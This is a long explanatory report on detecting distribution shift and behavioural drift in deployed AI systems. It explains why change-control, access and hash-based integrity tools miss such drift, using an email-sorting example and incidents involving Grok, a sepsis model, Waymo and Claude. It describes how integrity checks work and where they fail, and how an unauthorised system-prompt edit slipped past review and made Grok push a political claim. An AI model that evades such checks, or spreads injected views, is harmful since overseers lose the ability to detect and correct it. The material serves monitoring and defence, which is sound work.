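# Monitoring AI systems for distribution shift and behavioural drift, and why IT change-control tools miss it

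## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to drift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an AI system responds to the same or comparable inputs. People often call both "drift". Either can make a deployed system perform worse even though nobody has tampered with it.

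Organisations already guard their software against unwanted changes with change control, under which staff propose, review, approve, test and record each change, and integrity monitoring, which automatically checks that files and settings still match an approved version. Both deal with the parts of a system. Drift shows up in the data and the answers, so detecting it takes a different kind of measurement, and the practice is young. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, held three workshops on the subject in 2025. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists detecting drift among the barriers practitioners face and describes the field's common terminology as nascent.

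### The model and the system around it

A trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Training sets the function's parameters. Some models keep learning in use, but in most deployed models the parameters stay fixed unless someone changes them. A classifier with fixed parameters puts the same email in the same category in January and in June. If its results get worse in between, either its inputs have changed or what counts as a right answer has changed.

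A language model's function is just as fixed, but it outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The serving software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Under most settings the pick is partly random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to identical requests.

People use a model as part of an AI system that also includes instructions, settings, stored documents, tools and serving software, and each of these can alter the answer. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), writing about banks' model inventories in *Recursive Governance*, argue that an agent built on a language model cannot be reduced to its parameters, because what it computes also depends on the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and the software that coordinates them. They add that an outside provider often controls the underlying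 model, which can therefore change without any change event inside the bank. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise notes that revising instructions or document collections can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code.

A setting can affect a model's behaviour as much as a document can. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately trained a small model on harmful medical advice and found that it answered test questions differently with step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off, even though its parameters were the same.

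### How the data can shift

Let y stand for the right answer to an input x. The label is that answer once someone has verified it, which may happen late or never. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular right answer, and it splits in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each right answer given the input. P(y) is the share of cases in each true category, and P(x|y) describes what cases within a category look like. Each kind of shift changes one factor:

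- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes because the right answer for the same input has changed.

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate all three kinds of shift with a model that picks out relevant property news for a reader looking for an apartment. If a new editor changes the writing style but articles about dwelling houses remain relevant, that is covariate shift. If a crisis brings more articles about dwellings and fewer about holiday homes, that is label shift. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, so that articles that were relevant last month no longer are, that is concept shift.

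A distribution shift can be present from the first day of deployment. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students as its healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and diet, but the people tested in any clinic would have been a very different population.

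The definitions above largely follow Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, who call label shift "prior probability shift". They also tie each term to a direction of cause, so that covariate shift can occur only where the input determines the category, as they say it does in card fraud, and label shift only where the category produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that the condition on label shift is useful, since in many real tasks some features cause the category and others result from it. This report omits that condition because the data available to a monitor seldom shows what caused what.

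### An example: sorting email

A firm uses a language model to sort customer emails into urgent and routine. The model catches 90% of urgent emails and wrongly flags 10% of routine ones. In a busy month, 200 of every 1,000 emails are urgent. The model flags 180 of those and 80 of the 800 routine ones, so 180 of its 260 flags, about 69%, are correct.

The busy season ends and only 5% of emails are urgent. Urgent emails read as they did before, and so do routine ones, so this is a pure label shift. Out of 1,000 emails the model now flags 45 of the 50 urgent ones and 95 of the 950 routine ones. Only 45 of 140 flags are right, about 32%. If s is the share of urgent emails, the general formula is

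share of flags that are right = 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s))

The model file and its two error rates have not changed, but about two in three flagged emails are now routine, and staff who open them may reasonably conclude that somebody has broken the model. Overall accuracy is 90% in both months, so a dashboard that tracked only accuracy would show no change.

The error rates stay the same because a fixed model's output depends on the true category only through the input. If the inputs within each category are distributed as before, the outputs within each category must be too, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In their example, only the patients change, and a pneumonia detector that flagged 0.1% of chest X-rays in the months after its release flags 5% in January.

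Label shift can also change P(y|x), which accounts for a good deal of the confusion in the literature. Suppose 3% of urgent emails and 1% of routine ones consist of nothing but "please call me". When 20% of emails are urgent, such a message has about a 43% chance of being urgent; when 5% are, the chance is about 14%. P(y|x) has changed, although nobody has changed what "urgent" means. Webb and colleagues define "class drift" as any change in P(y|x), which includes both this case and true changes of meaning. Label shift can also meet the definition of covariate shift. If the text of every email fully determined its category, a change in the share of urgent emails would alter P(x) but not P(y|x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this second ambiguity by requiring that P(x|y) change in covariate shift. The same test resolves the first ambiguity, because a change in category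 shares is label shift if P(x|y) stays the same.

In this example, concept shift occurs when the firm signs a contract that promises a quick reply to every report of a late delivery, and so redefines "urgent" to include these reports, which used to be routine. Suppose 100 of the busy month's 1,000 emails are such reports and the model flags 10 of them, its usual rate for routine mail. The model now catches 190 of 300 urgent emails, or 63%, down from 90%. The emails and the model's answers have not changed. The model still flags the same 260 emails, and the share of those flags that are correct even rises, to 73%.

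Concept shift can occur without anyone redefining a word. Webb and colleagues describe two products, each with a 10% chance of a defect. The manufacturer then improves one of them until its chance is 5%. The mix of products stays the same, but the correct prediction for the improved product changes.

Without labels, the redefinition in the email example cannot be detected. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, a change that no amount of unlabelled data could reveal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) classifies covariate shift as observable without labels, label shift as partly observable and concept shift as not observable. In the simulated data streams of *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), a change in how the target is generated could lower accuracy without changing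 the input distribution.

### Behavioural drift

In the cases so far, the model would still give any particular email the same answer. Behavioural drift is a change in how the system responds to the same input. If r is the system's response to an input x and y is the correct response, behavioural drift is a change in P(r|x), whereas concept shift is a change in P(y|x).

Suppose a manager worries about missed complaints and has a line added to the email system's instructions telling it to mark an email as urgent when in doubt. The firm reviews and approves the edit. The system now catches 95% of urgent emails and wrongly flags 20% of routine ones. Of the busy month's 1,000 emails, it flags 350, and 190 of those are actually urgent.

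| Case, per 1,000 emails | Urgent emails | Flags | Flags that are right | Urgent emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy month | 200 | 260 | 180 (69%) | 90% |
| Label shift: fewer urgent emails | 50 | 140 | 45 (32%) | 90% |
| Concept shift: "urgent" redefined | 300 | 260 | 190 (73%) | 63% |
| Behavioural drift: new instruction | 200 | 350 | 190 (54%) | 95% |

The model file is identical in all four rows. The number of flags changes in the second and fourth rows, but only the fourth is behavioural drift, because in the second any given email would still get the same answer as before. A change in a system's output totals is therefore not enough to establish that its behaviour has changed. Someone has to compare its earlier and later outputs on the same inputs, or at least comparable ones.

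A simple measure of the change comes from *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely. For two versions of a system, g₁ and g₂, it is the share of requests on which they choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

If the new instruction only changes labels from "routine" to "urgent", it corrects the labels of 10 urgent emails and mislabels 80 routine ones, so D is 90/1,000, or 0.09. Because D counts both corrections and new mistakes, *RADE* treats a value above zero as a list of requests to inspect, not as a failure in itself. The paper acknowledges that D misses a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

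A system that picks its words partly at random will sometimes answer the same question differently, so D will be above zero even if nothing has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) separates this noise from drift by having chatbots score the same items in two runs a day over several weeks. For every model, answers differed more between consecutive days than between the two runs on a single day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for presidential actions. The same-day difference is noise, and the excess over it is evidence of drift, though it does not identify which part of the system changed.

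Whether a change counts as behavioural drift also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a firm adds a document to the library its chatbot searches, the model receives a new input, and a customer who repeats last week's question gets a different answer. Someone monitoring only the model would see this as a change in the data. It is more useful to treat it as behavioural drift in the whole system, because that system is what customers and regulators deal with.

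### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Any of these changes can be sudden or gradual. A change is sudden when a new definition of "urgent" takes effect on a Monday morning, and gradual when customers slowly give up long emails for two-line messages from their phones. Specialists often divide slow change further. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "gradual" when an old and a new pattern coexist while the new one takes over, and "incremental" when a single pattern evolves. Gama and colleagues illustrate incremental change with a sensor that wears out bit by bit. This section calls both kinds gradual, because the distinction matters less for monitoring than the fact that slow change can stay below an alarm's threshold for a long time.

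Sources disagree about whether recurring change counts as drift. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) counts the yearly rise in fraud around Black Friday as recurring drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change, which excludes predictable seasonal differences such as summers being hotter than winters. Under the definition of distribution shift used here, the answer depends on the reference data. If the firm tested its email model only on mail from March, the December rush is a shift, even though it is predictable. It would not be a shift if the firm had tested the model on a full year of mail.

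Two of the measures of drift that Webb and colleagues propose are magnitude, the distance between the distributions at the start and end of the drift, and path length, the total movement in between. A seasonal cycle that returns to where it began has a considerable path length but a magnitude of zero from one January to the next, so a yearly check would miss it.

### One word, several meanings

Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise the vocabulary in 2012, after finding conflicting definitions of covariate shift. Three years later, Webb and colleagues still found the terms used inconsistently, and by the time of *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) researchers had added new ones. "Concept drift" is the least consistently used term. Gama and colleagues use it for any change in P(x,y), while other authors reserve it for a change in P(y|x).

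Papers also use "behavioural drift" inconsistently. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies it to differences between repeated runs of an unchanged model, which are noise that has to be separated from drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it only to mean that agents develop strategies they did not show at first. Kaplan's "disposition drift" is a kind of behavioural drift in which a model's stable tendencies change, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

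IT departments also use "drift" to mean a change in a system's configuration. For example, the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes drift detection as a way to find resources whose configuration someone has changed outside CloudFormation, its tool for managing them from a template. This kind of drift doesn't necessarily affect an AI system's answers, which can also get worse while the configuration still matches the template exactly.

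From here on, "distribution shift" means a change in the data, and "behavioural drift" means a change in the system's responses. "Concept shift" replaces "concept drift" and means only a change in the right answer. A "configuration change" is any departure from an approved configuration. "Baseline" can mean either a set of earlier measurements, such as the busy month's 260 flags per 1,000 emails, or an approved configuration, such as the version of the instructions the firm signed off.

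## What do change-control and access-control tools check?

Change-control, integrity and access tools compare a system, or an attempt to alter it, with what an organisation has already approved. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a standard description of how they work. It is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalogue of safeguards for organisations, called "controls", and US federal agencies have to use it. Controls CM-2 to CM-6 cover configuration management, and SI-7 covers integrity. NIST's latest minor release, in August 2025, left the main text of all six unchanged.

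Many companies follow ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or undergo SOC 2 audits, which examine service providers' safeguards. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* maps NIST's change-control entry to items A.8.9 and A.8.32 of the ISO standard and to SOC 2's criterion CC8.1. NIST cautions that such mappings do not make two standards equivalent.

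### The approved configuration

Under CM-2, an organisation keeps a baseline configuration, which is a written specification of the system that staff have formally reviewed and agreed. Staff update it on a schedule and whenever someone installs or upgrades a component.

To write one, somebody has to decide what the system consists of. Under NIST's companion guide, *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019), the owner divides the system into configuration items, which can be servers, documents, scripts or custom code. Each item gets an identifier and version numbers, and the owner records enough about it to rebuild it from scratch. For the email-sorting system in the earlier example, the items might be the model file, the instructions, the settings and the serving software.

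The tools check only what is in the firm's inventory. If the firm tracks its servers but keeps the model's instructions in an untracked database field, the tools have no approved version to compare the current instructions with. Components that someone else runs tend to be missing too. NIST's guide excludes a server shared by several applications from those applications' inventories, because the application owners have no authority over it. By the same reasoning, a customer's inventory would exclude a supplier's model.

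CM-6 covers settings, which NIST defines as adjustable parameters that affect a system's security, privacy or functionality. That definition includes the switch for step-by-step reasoning that changed the answers Kaplan's model gave. In practice, the checks tend to focus on security. NIST asks for the most restrictive settings that still let the system function as required, and the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Configuration Management* describes tools that verify patches, compare security settings with an expected baseline and look for signs of a break-in.

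### A change request

Suppose the manager in the email example wants to add the "when in doubt" line to the instructions. Under CM-3, the firm first decides which kinds of change need approval. If those include edits to instructions, the manager submits the new wording and the reason for it.

Security and privacy staff then carry out the impact analysis in CM-4. They might ask whether the new line would let an outsider manipulate the sorting, or expose customers' data to more people. They would probably find nothing wrong. The edit's main drawback is that 80 more routine emails in every 1,000 reach the urgent queue, and CM-4 does not ask staff to assess quality problems like this.

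The request goes to a group that NIST calls a Configuration Control Board or Change Advisory Board, which approves or rejects it. For systems where a failure would do moderate or serious harm, NIST also requires the organisation to test and validate each change before finalising it. The organisation decides what to test. If the firm runs the new instructions on 1,000 old emails with known answers, it will see both the extra false alarms and the extra urgent emails caught, but it will miss both if it checks only that the system starts up and returns a label. Automatic blocking of unapproved changes is required only for high-impact systems, according to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a reference page on the control.

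Once the board has approved the tested change, staff put the new instructions into service. For some systems, they must then verify that the security and privacy safeguards affected by the change still work. The new instructions become part of the baseline configuration, and the firm keeps the old version to restore if needed. It also files the request, the analysis and the decision.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) requires the department's board to meet at least monthly and staff to look for unauthorised changes at least twice a year. Staff fill in a template to decide whether a change is minor or significant, and they must keep change records for at least six months. That minimum could be too short for investigating gradual drift, because the record of the edit that caused worse results may be gone by the time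 anyone notices them.

### An access decision

CM-5 governs who may make changes. When someone tries to save a new version of the instructions, the software identifies the account and checks whether that account may write to the file. It then allows or refuses the action and records the result. People decide the permissions beforehand, when they approve each account and its privileges under a separate control, AC-2.

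An organisation can tighten these rules by allowing changes only at set hours, or by requiring two qualified people to approve and carry out each one. It can also monitor accounts for unusual use, such as a login from an unfamiliar place. These measures check the person and the action, so the software will save a bad line if the manager has permission to edit the instructions.

### An integrity check

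SI-7 calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. A typical check of a file has five steps:

1. When the organisation approves the file, the tool runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length.
2. The tool stores that string, the hash, somewhere that people who can edit the file cannot reach.
3. At startup or at set intervals, the tool hashes the file that is actually in service.
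4. It compares the new hash with the stored one.
5. If they differ, it alerts staff. It may also restore the approved file or halt the system.

With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter changes the whole hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, so the chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original is negligible. All SHA-256 hashes are the same length, whether the input is a single word or a 100-gigabyte model file.

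An intruder who could replace both the file and the stored hash would escape detection. NIST therefore describes signed hashes, which the organisation signs with a secret key so that anyone with the matching public key can verify that they are genuine. This protection is often optional. According to its *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, includes the basic integrity check in some of its baselines but the cryptographic version in none.

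Hashing is well suited to a model's parameters, often called weights, because nobody can tell what a change to them does by reading them. Someone can retrain a model to give bad advice on one subject while leaving its other answers looking normal. A tester who never asks about that subject will miss the change, but the file's hash will differ. Hashing is also well suited to a model's instructions, where one added sentence can alter thousands of answers. But a hash can only show that a file is still the one the organisation approved. If someone tampered with the model before approval, later hash checks won't detect it.

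### What an alert means

These tools raise an alert when a recorded item differs from its approved version, or when someone acts, or tries to act, without permission. NIST notes that unauthorised changes can come from mistakes as well as malice. For example, a technician may have restored an old copy of the instructions. A hash will also fail to match if staff make an approved edit and forget to store the new hash.

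Neither kind of alert measures any effect on the system's answers. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions triggers the same mismatch alert as reversing their meaning.

### The Grok prompt

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began replying to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI attributed the replies to a change in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer supplies with every conversation. According to the company's statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, someone made the change without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not disclose who was responsible.

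Configuration tools are designed to catch this kind of change. An integrity check comparing the live prompt with the approved one every few minutes could have raised an alert before most users were awake. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit got around it. Users spotted the strange replies, and the problem lasted a few hours. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI had not explained how an unauthorised person got such access, or why the company failed to notice at first.

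xAI promised three measures, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to problems with Grok's answers that automated systems had missed.

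The extra checks are ordinary change and access control. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders only if Grok is running on that prompt, which they cannot confirm by reading it. The monitoring team is a different sort of safeguard because its members look at what Grok writes, so they could notice a fault whether or not anyone had changed the prompt.

The explanation depends on xAI's own account. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February 2025. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI also blamed the May edit for a later answer in which Grok doubted the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. A record of the edit would show that the prompt had changed, but not whether the change caused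 that answer. xAI could have tested that by asking the question many times with each version of the prompt.

### Unchanged parts and unchanged behaviour

An organisation that relies only on these tools assumes that a system will keep behaving as it did at approval if its configuration stays the same. This is reasonable for much conventional software. A payroll program that calculates tax correctly today will do so next month unless the tax rules change.

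For an AI system, it helps to write the assumption out. Let c be the recorded configuration. As before, x is an input, y the right answer and r the system's response. The share of wrong answers is

error rate = Σ P(x,y) × P(r ≠ y | x, c)

where the sum runs over all combinations of input and right answer. A fixed c guarantees a fixed error rate only if two conditions hold. The record has to cover everything that affects the response, including any stored documents and the supplier's model. And P(x,y), the mix of cases the system meets, has to stay the same. Integrity tools can help with the first condition, at least for the parts an organisation controls. They have no bearing on the second, because customers' emails are not configuration items.

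Here is what the tools would report in the email example, with one new case in which someone adds the manager's line without asking:

| Case | Integrity check | Access log | Change record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer urgent emails | Match | Nothing unusual | No entry |
| "Urgent" redefined in a contract | Match | Nothing unusual | No entry |
| New instruction, approved | Match with the updated baseline | Permitted edit | Full entry |
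| Same instruction, added without approval | Mismatch | Refused or permitted edit, depending on the account | No entry |

If the unapproved edit goes through, the system has the same instructions and behaves the same way in the last two cases. Only the unapproved edit raises an integrity alert, because the tool compares the file with a record of what people approved. In the first two cases nobody has altered the system, so all the tools can correctly report no changes while the system's results get worse.

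The assumption comes more from how people use the tools than from NIST's text. NIST asks organisations to review their baseline configurations periodically, and one of its monitoring controls covers changes in a system's environment as well as in the system itself.

### Approved changes and continuous monitoring

These controls therefore cover more than unauthorised changes. Integrity monitoring concentrates on those, but a change board exists to examine changes that people intend to make. NIST wants security and privacy specialists on the board because configuration changes "can have unintended side effects". Under SI-2, its control on fixing flaws, staff test updates for side effects before installing them. When it announced the 2025 release, NIST warned that patches can introduce new risks and impair operations if organisations manage them badly. Approved changes still go wrong, but the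 board has had a chance to consider their possible effects beforehand.

The catalogue also includes controls for monitoring the running system. CA-7 requires a continuous monitoring strategy with metrics, a schedule, analysis and a response to the results. SI-4 requires organisations to monitor for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use. In practice, organisations mostly use these controls to monitor security rather than drift. The usual tools for SI-4 are intrusion detection, malware protection, vulnerability scanners, and software that monitors audit records and network traffic. FedRAMP's guidance on SI-4 refers cloud providers to its rules on vulnerabilities and incident reporting. Under CA-7, organisations mostly check that their safeguards are in place and working, and update their hardware and software inventories.

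SI-4(13), an optional part of SI-4, is close to the methods used in drift monitoring. An organisation builds profiles of its normal traffic and events, then uses them to tune its monitoring devices. These profiles are a baseline of earlier measurements, so a sudden doubling in the number of emails might stand out. But a fall in the share of urgent emails would not stand out if the total stayed the same, because the profiles describe the traffic, not what the messages mean.

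CA-7 allows an organisation to measure more than this, because NIST lets each organisation choose its own metrics. The email firm could choose "share of urgent flags that staff confirm as urgent" and check it every week. It would need a way to collect the staff's verdicts and a rule for how large a fall should trigger an investigation. NIST is separately drafting overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI systems.

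## How does behaviour change without an unauthorised modification?

An AI system's results can change for four reasons without an unauthorised edit. The world around the system can change while the system stays the same. A change the organisation reviewed and approved can have unforeseen effects. A supplier can alter a component that the customer cannot inspect. The system can also build up memories and documents as people use it.

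The first of these routes is distribution shift, and the other three are behavioural drift. A tool that looks for unauthorised changes can work as designed and still miss all four.

### The world changes and the system does not

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the software company Epic Systems. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that they were getting too many.

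Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using one threshold throughout and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

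Part of that rise came from cancelled operations, which kept many healthier patients at home. But even if none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual, or whose symptoms resembled sepsis.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the Michigan alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection now often meant COVID-19. This is concept shift, because the most likely correct answer for the same readings had changed. The mix of patients had also changed. Neither paper shows how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy,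 and they note that even correct alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward.

Slower change can do similar damage. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into service. The study included only systems that nobody had retrained or adjusted in that time, and all four got worse.

One of them predicted which patients would soon need intensive care. In testing before release, it had an 82% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who went on to need it than to one who did not. That figure averaged 78% after the first six months in service. The accuracy of the risk estimates themselves deteriorated much more. Kopanitsa measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk, and found that it fell from 1.01 to 0.71.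 At a slope of 0.71, if the model puts one patient's odds at ten times another's, the true ratio is only about five (10^0.71 ≈ 5.1). A ward that sends for help whenever a score passes a fixed threshold would be relying on inaccurate risk estimates.

The declines were associated more with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. For example, recent vital signs or laboratory results were more often unavailable when the model ran. This correlation comes from a single organisation and does not prove that missing data caused the declines, but it suggests that missing and late data are worth investigating.

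Changes to other IT systems can also shift a model's input data. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a hospital's records software can redefine a variable that a model depends on. The hospital may well have filed a change request for that update under the records system, while the model's own change record stays empty. They recommend that IT departments flag every hospital-wide change that affects the data going into a model.

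A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 disrupted Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. This had worked in smaller outages. When nearly a third of the city lost power, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in a day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street. Waymo paused the service.

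Waymo has not published the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a hypothetical example shows how this sort of failure happens. If a team can answer 10 requests a minute and receives 8, the cars hardly wait. If it receives 30, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and must wait an hour. Each car may be working as designed, so a test of one car at one dark light would have found no fault. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively.

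### An approved change has an unforeseen effect: Claude in 2025

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two episodes in which its own changes made Claude models give worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers the first, in August and September 2025, when three bugs overlapped.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Ordinary requests got worse answers there. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

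About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). In practice the errors clustered, because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the server that had answered the first. Some users therefore got a long series of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

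A second bug came from a faulty configuration that engineers deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A person who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

A repair exposed the third bug. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Different steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, they deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program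 that translates code into instructions for the chip. The fault sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

This fault appeared only with certain settings and certain numbers of requests processed together. Switching debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear, and the same request might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the rewrite for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and, after noticing complaints that fitted the bug, for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

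Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month because the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. The company was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations, checking answers by hand and releasing changes to small groups first. These checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result still passes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

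Anthropic also blames noisy evaluations. As a rough calculation, suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. The overall success rate then falls by 0.16 points if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by 3.2 points if 16% are. If engineers run a 1,000-question test twice on a model that gets about 80% right, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points from chance alone. They would not notice the first fall, and could mistake even the second for chance. This assumes that the test questions go through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which would have a better chance of catching such an error.

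Users supplied much of the missing evidence. Anthropic says their descriptions of specific changes and examples of odd answers helped it isolate the bugs. It had already credited "detailed community reports" in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, a week before it declared the incident over.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second episode, in March and April 2026, involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. The models' parameters did not change, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes, and neither did the API.

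On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but Anthropic accepted the loss in return for speed and told users about the change in the product. It misjudged how much they would mind. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. InfoQ writes that the company's internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems, which isn't quite right for this one, since the tests had shown the drop in intelligence.

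The change on 26 March had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. To make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the session resumed. The code instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude carried on with its task while losing the record of why it had chosen each step, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also stopped the program from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints about reaching usage limits too soon.

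The faulty code had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests of small pieces of the program, and end-to-end tests of the whole. Anthropic's staff had also used the product themselves. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released the fix on 10 April. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

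On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, which included the instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed the change on 20 April.

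Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but again found it hard to tell the reports from normal variation. At first, neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. Many staff were using a different build of the program from the public one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the explanation followed weeks of user backlash.

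Anthropic says that users who sent feedback, or posted examples it could reproduce, "ultimately allowed" it to find and fix the faults. According to InfoQ, one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms fit the causes it found. Her method is close to drift monitoring, since she measured the system's behaviour over time without access to Anthropic's change records.

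### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

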